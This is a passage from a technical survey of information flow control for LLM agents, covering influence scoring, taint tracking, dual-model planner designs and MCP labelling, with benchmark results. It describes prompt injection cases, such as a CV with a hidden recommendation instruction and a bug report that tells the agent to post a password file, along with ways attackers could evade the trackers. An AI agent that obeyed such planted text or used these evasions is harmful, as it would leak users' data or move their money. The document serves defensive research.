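J describes how the model's internal state changes when the embeddings change. W turns that state into a score for each possible next token, and F describes how changes in those scores affect the probabilities. I is the identity matrix, and τ sets the size of the random changes. Computing M exactly would take thousands of passes through a large model, so the program estimates M's trace from a few random probes.

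In the paper's main example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires five years of experience. One applicant's CV shows only two years but contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else. A program can use these figures to treat the recommendation as untrusted without distrusting every decision the agent makes after opening a CV.

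Štorek and colleagues tested the scores on runs by six open-weight models. They first assumed a perfect list of which words were private or planted, and checked how well the scores separated runs with a violation from runs without one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 50 most influential tokens, the method averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks. It did better on all three than RTBAS, an earlier system that uses the model's attention scores. The weaker result on privacy leaks matters here because confidentiality labels have to catch them.

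Harmless flows can also score high, because a useful answer has to draw on some of the input. The full system therefore shows the most influential spans to a second language model, which allows or denies the call. On the two injection benchmarks, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched GPT-5.5 at less than an eightieth of the cost, even though Qwen saw only three spans and GPT-5.5 read the entire run. The program can also compute the scores on a different model from the agent's. A stand-in with 0.6 billion parameters did almost as well as the original model with about 120 billion, so the method may work for closed models too.

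The method has a computer-checked proof of "local soundness", which means that as changes to a span become very small, any amount by which the score understates the information flow shrinks faster than the changes do. Confidentiality depends on whether the output would differ if the secret were different. That can involve larger changes, such as replacing "positive" with "negative" in a medical record, which the proof does not cover. The proof also covers only the score, so the second model can still make the wrong decision.

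The score can miss a leak when the model is confident in its answer. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the model gives one of them probability p. Every entry of F then has size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If someone asks an agent whether a patient's test was positive and the model answers "yes" with near certainty, that one word discloses the result, yet the score can be close to zero. Xu and colleagues proved this weakness in general while developing their own tool, Sightline. They also found that it matters in practice, because in one in five outputs from Qwen 3 8B, the model left less than 1% of the probability for any other token.

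Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions in most language models. If no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, a small change to that input cannot affect the output. But models attend at least slightly to everything, so this test alone rules out almost no inputs. An input that receives little attention can still decide the output, and a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real flows, such as 1%.

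At that setting, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows in projects it had not seen and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the label creep, and no attack got past a policy against untrusted actions. Sightline has the best balance of accuracy and speed among these methods. But with this method a missed flow is a potential leak, because the program keeps the original text and gives it a label that is too permissive. The 1% is also an average over calls that resemble the calibration data, and attackers have an incentive to produce calls that differ from that data.

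### Tracing flows from outside the model

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from *Ghost in the Agent*, uses a log of the agent's tool calls, memory operations and written reasoning to build a graph of where each piece of text came from. It keeps the graph between sessions, so it can connect a note saved on Monday to an email sent on Thursday. For each sensitive call, it first looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text, then for copied wording and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model to predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral, such as "No relevant information found."

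NeuroTaint's developers built a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text reaches or influences a sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built on their formal model:

| How the untrusted text shows up in the call | Flows | Missed by NeuroTaint | Missed by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact marker | 15 | 0 | 6 |
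| Copied wording | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| Similar meaning in other words | 85 | 10 | 45 |
| One passage from a long source | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Only through the agent's decision | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| All flows | 200 | 13 | 92 |

In the 200 scenarios without such a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and FIDES raised 106. FIDES's false alarms are examples of label creep. It flagged these scenarios because the agent had read an untrusted source before making a sensitive call, even though the source did not influence that call.

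The 92 missed flows are harder to interpret. A loop that joins every label into the context should not miss any flow within a session, so the developers seem to have tested something narrower that follows known paths between tools. Forty of the misses come from four frameworks on which FIDES flagged nothing, which looks more like a setup problem than a limit of the method. The two systems were almost equal on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of unsafe actions that other researchers built.

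NeuroTaint audits finished runs, so in its current form it cannot block a call. The audit adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, and the developers present the tool as a complement to systems that enforce policies live. Running the same checks before each call would make the agent wait for a second model whenever the text comparisons found nothing. It would also let through the calls involved in the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed.

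Developers can look for risky flows even earlier, in the program's source code. Ordinary taint analysis has no rule for what happens to a value inside a model call. In their study of Python programs, Xu and colleagues add such a rule by sorting a value's possible effects on the output into 24 categories, which range from exact copying through summaries and yes-or-no decisions to no effect. The analysis stops tracking a value if the model ignored it, refused the request, or lacked the information or tools to use it. A second language model then reads the source code and judges whether the output can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a database command.

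Reviewers had checked 353 pairs of values and dangerous operations by hand, and found that 110 were real flows:

| Method | False alarms | Missed flows |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 243 | 0 |
| Use the categories alone | 204 | 2 |
| Use the categories, then check the code | 2 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from the second stage. False alarms in these programs arose mainly because the model's output never reached the dangerous operation, which a better account of the model itself could not have fixed. The first stage is also weak because Xu and colleagues assigned the categories from outputs that a model had produced for plausible, harmless values. A model that ignores a harmless value may not ignore one written by an attacker. If the method wrongly treats a value as ignored, it gives no warning of the vulnerability, so it suits code review better than decisions about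 live calls.

### Attackers who know the method

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues prevents an attacker from getting untrusted text into an answer labelled "trusted". At most, the attacker can add distracting material so that the program fails to relax the label, which makes the agent less useful. The other methods keep the original output and only estimate where it came from, so an attacker can benefit by making a text's influence look smaller than it is.

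An attacker can evade these tracking methods in several general ways. An instruction that makes the model very confident produces a weak signal in methods that measure sensitivity. Repeating the same content in several places defeats tests that remove one piece at a time, because the remaining copies still produce the same output. Xu and colleagues found that, on duplicated content, such a test was only slightly better than guessing on some models, while Sightline was almost perfect. An attacker can also reword a message until it falls below a similarity threshold, or spread its influence over many steps. If a second model makes the final decision, the attacker's text may mislead that model too. These attacks are easier to rehearse when the tracking method uses a small public stand-in model, because the attacker can run the same model.

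A fast estimator can still be useful if nobody relies on it for safety. The program could use Sightline to guess which documents a call doesn't need, and then have the model rewrite the call without them. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other ways of estimating influence can replace theirs. In Alex's session, the model would rewrite the weather search without seeing the payslip or the library's web page, and the search could run. If the estimator had guessed wrong, Alex would get a poor search query, but the salary would not be in it. The program would need a second model call each time it relaxed a label, and the decision to relax it could still reveal roughly one bit of information. A designer who wants to avoid the estimate can keep the payslip out of the model's context from the start.

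## How can an agent handle data without reading it?

Alex's agent can report the net pay without its model reading the payslip. The program stores the payslip in a variable, a named slot in its own memory, and gives the model only the name. The model calls a second model to extract the net pay, receives the name of the variable that holds the result, and writes its reply as "Your net pay is #answer-1#". The program fills in the figure when it shows the sentence to Alex. If the program handles the library's web page the same way, the context label stays at (trusted, public) through all five errands, so the weather search, the train search and the lunch message can run.

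Simon Willison described the "dual LLM pattern" in 2023. One model plans and calls tools without reading restricted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. Costa and colleagues combined the pattern with their labelled loop to build FIDES.

### Variables

FIDES hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the context label stricter. When a tool result arrives, the program compares the label on each field with the context label. Fields that may flow to the context stay visible, and the program moves every other field into a new variable along with its label. If only integrity mattered and the mail server had verified the sender, the planner might see an email like this:

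```
sender:   priya@example.com
date:     2 December
subject:  #read_emails-0.subject#
body:     #read_emails-0.body#
```

The planner can use any of these names as an argument in a later call. Just before the call runs, the program replaces the name with the text it stands for, and the policy engine checks the label on that text. So the decision to make a call can be trusted even when one of the call's arguments is not. For a tool that sends messages, a designer can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept a message body from the web.

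Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents to choose its next step. FIDES lets it read the variable, but the contents then enter the conversation and their label permanently joins the context label. CaMeL, a similar system, doesn't allow this, so its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

### Yes-or-no answers

Instead of opening a variable, the planner can often ask the quarantined model a question about it. The program gives that model the question and the contents of the variables the planner has named. An instruction planted in those contents cannot make the quarantined model call a tool, because that model has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which the program labels like any other tool result, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

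In the full design, the planner also fixes the format of the answer, such as true or false, one item from a list, or free text. The program enforces the format with constrained decoding, which means that at each step it lets the model choose only tokens that fit. FIDES then adds the format to the label, ordering formats by how much information they can carry:

```
bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string
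```

A value with n possible forms carries at most log₂ n bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three options about 1.6, while free text has no fixed limit. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can turn a yes into a no but cannot fit a new instruction into the answer. A policy may therefore let the planner make consequential calls after reading an untrusted yes or no, which is a small endorsement. Because a yes or no reveals at most one bit, a policy may also release one derived from secret data, which is a small declassification.

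The limit restricts the amount of information, but even a small amount can do harm. If the planner asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays it on a yes, the attacker needs only one bit. The limit also applies to each answer separately. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with fifty answers has the same type label as a context with one, although the fifty can carry fifty bits. A designer who relies on this argument needs to count the questions separately.

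Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *APPA*. When their agent needs to read untrusted text, it starts a temporary copy of itself, which reads the text and returns a value from a fixed set. The program then discards the copy, and the original conversation keeps its label. They point out that an attacker who controls the copy can still make it return a false value from the set. Their system checks the form of the answer automatically, but someone has to decide explicitly whether to trust its content.

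### Three tasks

Costa and colleagues use three office tasks to show what this design can and cannot do. In each, the emails are untrusted, and the policy allows a call only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context.

In the first task, a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack:

```
read_emails(number=3)                       → #emails
send_message(to=colleague, message=#emails)
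```

A plain agent would read the emails before writing the second call, so the policy would block that call. With variables, the planner writes the same call without reading the emails, so the policy allows the message to be sent. The variable also keeps the emails' lists of permitted readers. A policy that also required permitted flow would block the message unless the colleague was already allowed to read all three emails.

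In the second task, the user wants a summary sent instead. Someone has to read the emails, so the planner gives the job to the quarantined model:

```
read_emails(number=3)                       → #emails
query_llm("Summarise these", #emails)       → #summary
send_message(to=colleague, message=#summary)
```

In the third task, the agent should create a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. The planner now needs to learn something from the emails:

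```
read_emails(number=3)                                 → #emails
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #emails,
          output=bool)                                → #found
inspect(#found)                                       → true
query_llm("Extract the event details", #emails)       → #details
set_event(#details)
```

The third call reveals one untrusted word to the planner, so strictly the context is now untrusted and the policy should block the last call. The task succeeds only if the policy makes an exception for yes-or-no answers, and that exception covers only the decision to create an event. The time and the guests come from the answer to the second question, which can contain whatever the sender of the email wanted. If creating the event sends out invitations, an attacker may be able to choose who receives them.

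The first two tasks are data-independent, which means that one fixed sequence of calls works whatever the data turns out to be. The third is data-dependent. Let S(d) be the set of call sequences, including the final answer, that solve a task when the stored data is d. A task is data-independent if

```
S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅
```

over every possible state of the data. Here a variable name counts as part of a call, and the text behind it does not. The third task fails the test because a mailbox with a meeting request needs a call to set_event and a mailbox without one must not have it, so no sequence belongs to both sets.

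### The 2025 tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four environments, which are an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Based on the percentages they report, about 26 of the user tasks need only variables, 51 also need a quarantined model, and 20 are data-dependent. In the security test, they paired every user task with every attacker goal from the same environment. The simulated attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions in data that the agent would read. Most runs used GPT-4o, now an old model.

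Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner sometimes read a variable's contents and followed instructions it found there. No injections succeeded against an agent that could pass variables along but not read them. Tool Filter, a defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools before it starts, allowed 20. With policy checks, no injection succeeded against any agent that used labels, including the plain one.

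These counts leave out attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful but the researchers rejected after reading the runs. In some, the agent requested a forbidden call but the policy stopped it. In others, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only the wording of an answer.

The differences between the agents lie in how much work they could finish. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

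| Suite | Share of tasks that are data-independent | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, checks | FIDES, checks | FIDES with o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 95 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 90 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 56 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 57 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent when both used GPT-4o. With o1, an early reasoning model, the gap grew to 16 points. The travel tasks are the exception, because many of them use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context. The checks didn't reduce the number of travel tasks the plain agent completed, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES.

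In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 completed about as many tasks as there are data-independent ones, which is roughly what its designers consider ideal under these policies. The policies cause most of the remaining failures by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Once the planner has read the file, the policy blocks the payment whether the instructions are honest or malicious, so no improvement in the model can change the outcome.

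The agents completed some tasks by luck. Every travel task requires reading text hidden in a variable, but the agent that could never look inside variables still passed 43% of them with GPT-4o and no policy checks. Costa and colleagues found that it guessed, for instance by recommending a hotel without having seen any ratings. With o1, it passed only 2%. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES judged the transactions by their size, without reading their descriptions, and changed the password while its context was still trusted.

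Two choices limit what these tests show about privacy. The program created variables only for untrusted data, so private data from trusted sources went straight into the context. The tests therefore show little about the kind of label creep that Alex's payslip causes. The agent also ran without constrained decoding, which the researchers found unnecessary for most of the tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's evaluation didn't use its exception for short answers, so these results don't test it.

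### Newer models

Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES in 2026 and compared it with PRUDENTIA, their extension of it. PRUDENTIA tells the planner which labels its data carries and which policy governs each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any human approval:

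| Model | Plain agent with label checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised FIDES's score by only 7 points. Giving GPT-5 the rules added another 16, largely because a planner opens variables less often when it is told the consequences. GPT-4o did worse with the same information, so the approach seems to need a capable model. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may do better still, but the tasks that fail by design will keep failing unless the policy changes.

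The extra steps make tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, the plain agent with label checks cost an average of 0.4 to 1.1 US cents per task, depending on the suite, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

Hiding text from an agent can also help it complete its tasks. WASP is a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The agent has to post a comment or upvote a post, both data-independent tasks, on a page that also contains text planted to redirect it. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for approval. With o3-mini on the Reddit site, it completed 58% of the tasks, compared with 25% for an unprotected agent, which the planted text often confused.

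Other 2026 results suggest the same conclusion, although they come from different benchmarks and their figures are not directly comparable. Kravchenko and colleagues report that their agent completed 64–91% of its tasks and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual-model split to agents that operate a computer, using nine planners, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It concludes that planner quality has the largest effect on how many tasks the agent completes.

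### Agents that remember earlier requests

A variable in FIDES belongs to one conversation, but personal agents keep information across conversations. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the stored invoice enters the planner's context, the planner can follow the planted instruction. Even if the planner never sees the invoice and makes the right plan, the payment can go to the attacker's account.

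SPA's planner runs once for each request and writes the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan is a list of steps in a small language with only six kinds of step. They retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question the quarantined model, display something, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. For Tuesday's request, the plan might be:

```
retrieve   acme-invoice                             → invoice
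ask        "Which account and amount?", invoice     → payment
call       send_money(payment.account, payment.amount)
```

Before anything runs, a checker computes the label on every value in the plan. The invoice came from outside and is untrusted, so the account number is untrusted too. If send_money requires trusted arguments, the checker rejects the plan. If the plan passes, an ordinary program executes it exactly as written. The planner cannot revise its plan after a refusal or tool result, because that would open it to outside influence again. As a result, it also cannot recover from an honest mistake.

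SPA saves each result with a label and a description of its format, what it represents and which request produced it. When the planner handles a later request, it sees only the descriptions, which were written during the earlier request before any tool had run. If a plan retrieves a saved value, the original label comes back with it, so an invoice labeled untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

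The checker also tracks how data affects decisions, which FIDES does not. Everything inside a branch inherits the label of the data that the branch depends on. In the earlier example, Alex's agent loaded a hospital's parking page or a café's menu depending on a private diary. SPA would give both page loads the diary's label and reject the plan if the web may not receive diary data. The refusal reveals nothing about the diary's contents, because the checker uses only the plan and the labels.

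Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They used AgentDojo and a version of it that they had made by splitting each task into two to five successive requests. Each configuration faced 949 attack runs:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
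| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | on | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan first stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The 0.2% in the last row comes from two travel runs in which the checker rejected the plan, so the benchmark seems to have scored them wrongly.

When an earlier request had stored a result in memory and a later request needed it, the later request's plan retrieved it 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them. If we include cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything, the rates were 80% and 73%.

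The memory's security is harder to judge from these tests. When Girrens and Wang turned off label checks and let the planner read the stored values, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They acknowledge that the benchmark's attack was not designed to lie dormant and take effect in a later request, so it hardly tests the danger SPA was built to address.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools, which the formal model behind FIDES assumes are honest. In this mode, a language model invents the tools that the request seems to need, and the program matches them to real ones after planning. About three quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage. With label checks on, the agent completed only 7% of the single-request tasks, too few for this protection to be useful for now.

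### When hidden text is false

A malicious email can still corrupt the agent's answer even if the planner never reads it. In the summary task, one of the three emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would send that summary. Costa and colleagues accept this. One of the AgentDojo attacks makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit, and they don't count it as a successful injection because it changes neither the agent's actions nor who can read private data. FIDES still labels the text as untrusted, so a product could block it or warn the user. Their count of zero successful injections means that no attacker took control of the agent's actions, though attackers may still have influenced some answers.

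*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows with machine-checked proofs that in the dual-model design, an injection can never add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong, though a wrong answer may still leak data. In one example, an agent reads its user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the stranger. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes. Labels stop this leak because any reply from a model that has read private notes is marked private, but for the same reason they also stop a reply that uses nothing from the notes.

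The planner should have given the quarantined model only the email. The legitimate reply would have been the same, and the model would have had no notes to quote. Variables make this easy because the planner has to name each piece of data it passes to the model.

Dongol also proves that implicit flows can get past such labels. Another agent sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, so an attacker who controls the answer can reveal one bit of the notes. SPA's rule for branches is meant to catch this kind of leak.

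For actions such as payments, a false value can do as much damage as a planted command. With label checks off, four attacks succeeded against SPA on single requests, all in one banking task. The plans were fixed in advance, but the quarantined model read text the attacker had planted, and its answers went into the tool calls. Three of the attacks moved money and the fourth changed a password.

Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy against falsified text, which requires both the decision to make a call and every argument of the call to be trusted. SPA enforces this kind of rule. It stopped all four attacks, but its checker rejected about half of all plans, and the share of completed tasks fell from 53% to 29%. SPA also checks secrecy and branches, but Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to plans that used untrusted tool output as an argument.

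Such a policy would refuse all three office tasks, even if every email were harmless, because the forwarded text, the summary and the meeting details all come from outside. For work like this, the variables would make the agent no more useful than the plain loop with its single context label. The policy mainly allows tasks whose arguments come from the user's own request or from sources the designer already trusts.

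It makes more sense to follow Kolluri and colleagues and restrict only the arguments that can do serious harm. A payment tool could then accept any text as the payment reference, as long as the account number is trusted. The FIDES design already allows this, and Girrens and Wang list it as one way SPA could recover some of its lost usefulness. COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), adds limits on branch decisions and the values in each action, but leaves the meaning of permitted actions as an open problem. These rules are specific to each tool, so someone has to review a product's tools and decide which arguments an outsider must never control.

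## Where do labels and policies come from in a working product?

The formal models start with labelled data and tools that already have policies, but in a product someone has to supply both. A developer needs a label for what each tool returns, a rule for how the labels on its arguments affect the result, and a policy on when it may run. Microsoft, for example, has published a labelling gateway, a program that sits between the agent and ordinary MCP servers. For every tool on a new server, a developer must define the structure of the results, write a Python function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy.

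### Records that can supply labels

The easiest labels to obtain come from access rules that another system already keeps. An email lists its sender and recipients, a shared document has an access list, a chat channel has members, and a code repository is either public or open only to its collaborators. A program can look these up, so nobody has to label each item by hand. But the records show who can open something, which may differ from who should. If a company accidentally leaves a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, the spreadsheet's label will also allow all staff to read it.

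Some data, including whatever the user types, comes with no record of who may read it. Costa and colleagues label the user's request (trusted, public) by default. If Alex types a home address or asks for clinics that treat a particular illness, no access list marks the words as private, so a permitted-flow check would let the agent send them anywhere. Photos and saved notes rarely come with a list of readers, although a cautious designer can label them for the user alone. Where records do exist, they tend to leave out the person the data is about. For example, an email from a doctor to Alex about Alex's mother lists only Alex and the doctor.

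Integrity labels take more judgement, because a record of who wrote something does not settle whether an agent should trust it. Even products that handle the same GitHub content disagree. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the label rules in version 1.0.5 of GitHub's MCP server. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out the rules for GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on repositories. Microsoft's article gives a third, simpler version:

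| Content | Microsoft | GitHub MCP server | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged file in a public repository | untrusted | untrusted | "merged", the highest of five levels |
| Newcomer's issue in a public repository | untrusted | untrusted | "unapproved" or "none" |
| File on a private repository's main branch | trusted | trusted | "merged" |
| Issue in a private repository | trusted | untrusted | "approved" |

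The MCP server's developers treat merged public files as untrusted because anyone could have submitted them in a pull request. Agentic Workflows treats the same files as trusted because a maintainer accepted them, which assumes the maintainer would have noticed instructions aimed at an agent. For private issues, the server's stricter rule seems safer, since a colleague's bug report may quote an email from an outsider.

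Agentic Workflows also uses its labels differently. The maintainer sets a minimum level, and the program removes anything below it before the agent reads the rest. This avoids label creep, but the agent cannot work on the removed items. Maintainers can let particular items through by adding a tag or, if they have enabled the option, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up meant as thanks would then count as an endorsement. The program also tracks which data came from private repositories but does not yet act on those labels, so it cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another.

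### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can only use a label if the tool's server has a way to send it. In March 2026, a post from Model Context Protocol (2026) listed a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft. Microsoft's prototypes instead put labels in MCP's general metadata field, which older clients can ignore. The message to the launch team from the start of this reference carries these labels, shown here with shortened user IDs:

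```
"com.github.ifc/labels": {
  "$":
    { "confidentiality": "public", "integrity": "untrusted" },
  "$.arguments.content":
    { "confidentiality": ["user-1", "user-2"], "integrity": "trusted" }
}
```

The dollar sign refers to the whole call, and the longer path to the message text. Here the agent's context was untrusted when it decided to post, but the text is trusted and only two people may read it. Any part of the call without its own label inherits the label of the part that contains it. A server can send policies through the same metadata field when it lists its tools. Microsoft writes these policies in Rego, a language for access rules.

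For servers that provide neither labels nor policies, Microsoft suggests using hints that MCP already supports. A client could always allow tools marked as read-only and confined to a closed system, and ask the user before running tools marked as destructive. It could label results from the open internet as untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login as private. This saves a lot of work, but the hints come from the server, and under the protocol's safety rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients should consider them untrusted unless they trust that server.

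### How far the prototypes have got

GitHub's MCP server sends labels only if the client requests them with a special header. For confidentiality, it sends only "public" or "private". The client looks up a private repository's actual readers when data is about to leave. An earlier draft looked up the readers during each search, which could take 60 requests for 30 results from different private repositories. The later lookup takes fewer requests and uses the current list of readers, but the client has to record which repositories its data came from.

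GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for information flow control behind a setting called FIDES_IFC. With the setting on, the agent keeps a context label, attaches it to each tool call, and enforces built-in policies for some of the GitHub MCP server's tools. Microsoft says the feature does not yet cover all of those tools or support any other MCP server. A developer who also connects a mail server would therefore get no protection from it against leaks by email.

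The most complete version is in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental feature of the Python package. Microsoft's documentation describes it as Python-only, with a .NET version to follow. The developer labels each source in code and sets limits on each sink:

```
post_comment:  max_allowed_confidentiality = "public"
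write_file:    accepts_untrusted = False
```

In Microsoft's example, an instruction planted in a bug report tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The first limit blocks the comment, and the second would block an attempt to overwrite a file. Depending on a setting, the program refuses such calls or asks the user.

The framework has three confidentiality levels: public, private and "user identity" for the most sensitive data. Levels are easier to assign than lists of readers, but they cannot specify which colleagues may see the data. Priya's sales figures and Marco's question would both be private, so a mail tool that accepts private data could send Marco the figures. A developer could limit the tool to public data, but then the agent could answer almost no internal email.

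A developer can also run the module without blocking anything and study what it would have blocked. This is a sensible first step for an existing agent, because the developer can find mistakes in the labels before they interrupt anyone's work.

### The policy for posting to a channel

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is short enough to follow line by line. In simplified notation, it works like this:

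```
1  default: deny
2  trusted = whether the label on the whole call is "trusted"
3  readers = people who may read the message text
4  members = people now in the channel
5  missing = members who are not among the readers
6  if trusted:                    allow
7  else if count(missing) = 0:    allow
8  else if count(missing) >= 0:   ask the user
9  else:                          deny
```

Line 1 refuses the call if the rules below produce no decision. Lines 2 and 3 take labels from the call. For line 4, the policy engine gets the channel's current members by calling another tool on the chat server. Line 5 subtracts one set of people from the other. The check does not cover someone who joins the channel next week, who may be able to scroll back and read the message.

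If the context is trusted, line 6 allows the message without asking, whoever is in the channel. If the context is untrusted, line 7 allows the message if every member may read it. The labelled call above has an untrusted context and two permitted readers, so if a third person is in the channel, line 8 applies and the system asks the user, listing the people who would gain access.

If the engine has a list of members, the condition in line 8 is always true, because a set cannot have fewer than zero members. The policy then never reaches the "deny" in line 9, and the user can approve any message. Line 9 can still apply if the lookup fails, because in Rego a condition that depends on a missing value is not met. An organisation that wants to forbid some messages, such as patient records in a company-wide channel, would have to add its own rule above line 6.

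Line 3 has a smaller problem. The policy requires a list of readers, but the label can also be the single word "public". Unless the label function converts that word first, the printed code produces an empty list and prompts the user about a message that anyone may read.

Line 6 treats the user's instruction as consent to whatever the agent posts as a result. Suppose Alex asks the agent to tell the launch team the new model's release date, and the agent finds the date in a trusted planning document that also gives the budget. Alex has clearly agreed to share the date, even with team members who cannot open the document. If the agent adds the budget to its message, the policy allows that too, although Alex never mentioned the budget and has not seen the message.

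Microsoft describes this rule as robust declassification, but that property only keeps outsiders from triggering a release. An instruction is good evidence of consent if the user named both the information and the people who should get it. The evidence is much weaker if the model chose either one, but this policy treats both cases the same because it checks only labels, not the instruction. Without line 6, the system would ask Alex for approval in both cases. One of the questions would be unnecessary, but the other would let Alex stop the release of the budget.

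### Wrong and missing labels

Even people who build these systems make mistakes with labels. In May 2026, a developer working on GitHub's MCP server added labels to its issue search tool (gokhanarkan, 2026, *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*). One search can return results from several repositories, so the server has to combine their labels. The first version labelled a mix of public and private results "public". The tests passed because they checked for the same wrong label, and an automated code review raised three other points but missed this one. A human reviewer pointed out that anyone who reads the combined results needs access to every private repository in them, and the developer corrected the rule before merging the change.

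A companion change labelled the results of every repository search as public because the person searching could already see them. This confuses what the user may read with what everyone may read. The mistake matters because the Invariant Labs attack leaked the names of private projects. Version 1.0.5, published five days after the first correction, uses the corrected rule for both kinds of search. It still labels an empty result public because it contains no repository data. But an empty result can also reveal private information, such as when an agent searches a company's private issues for "layoffs" and finds nothing.

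In the May changes, the server left the label off if it could not check whether a repository was private. How the client treats the unlabeled output depends on its default. According to Microsoft's announcement, Agent Framework treats output as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool. But Microsoft's documentation says the default is untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed.

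The second default is better, but when a label is missing, it protects only against planted instructions. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the program will treat its results as public and let the agent post them anywhere. A default of untrusted and private would prevent this, but it would also block more harmless calls. Microsoft's suggestion for MCP servers, to assume that anything behind a login is private, is a reasonable compromise.

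### Labelling tools instead of data

Labeling individual results takes work, so a simpler design labels tools instead. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents one such system, SAMOS. The tool's developer or the administrator gives each tool two labels, one for the most confidential data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is either "high" or "low". A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers keeps a label for the session and checks every call, so neither the agent nor its planner has to change. A tool built into the agent, such as a command line, would bypass the gateway.

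Each tool can also declare which websites, files, programs and software libraries it needs. An administrator can use these declarations to run the tool in a container that blocks all other access. A calculator, for instance, doesn't need the internet, so its container can block network access, and even a malicious calculator then cannot send data to its maker. This helps less with an email tool, which needs a network connection.

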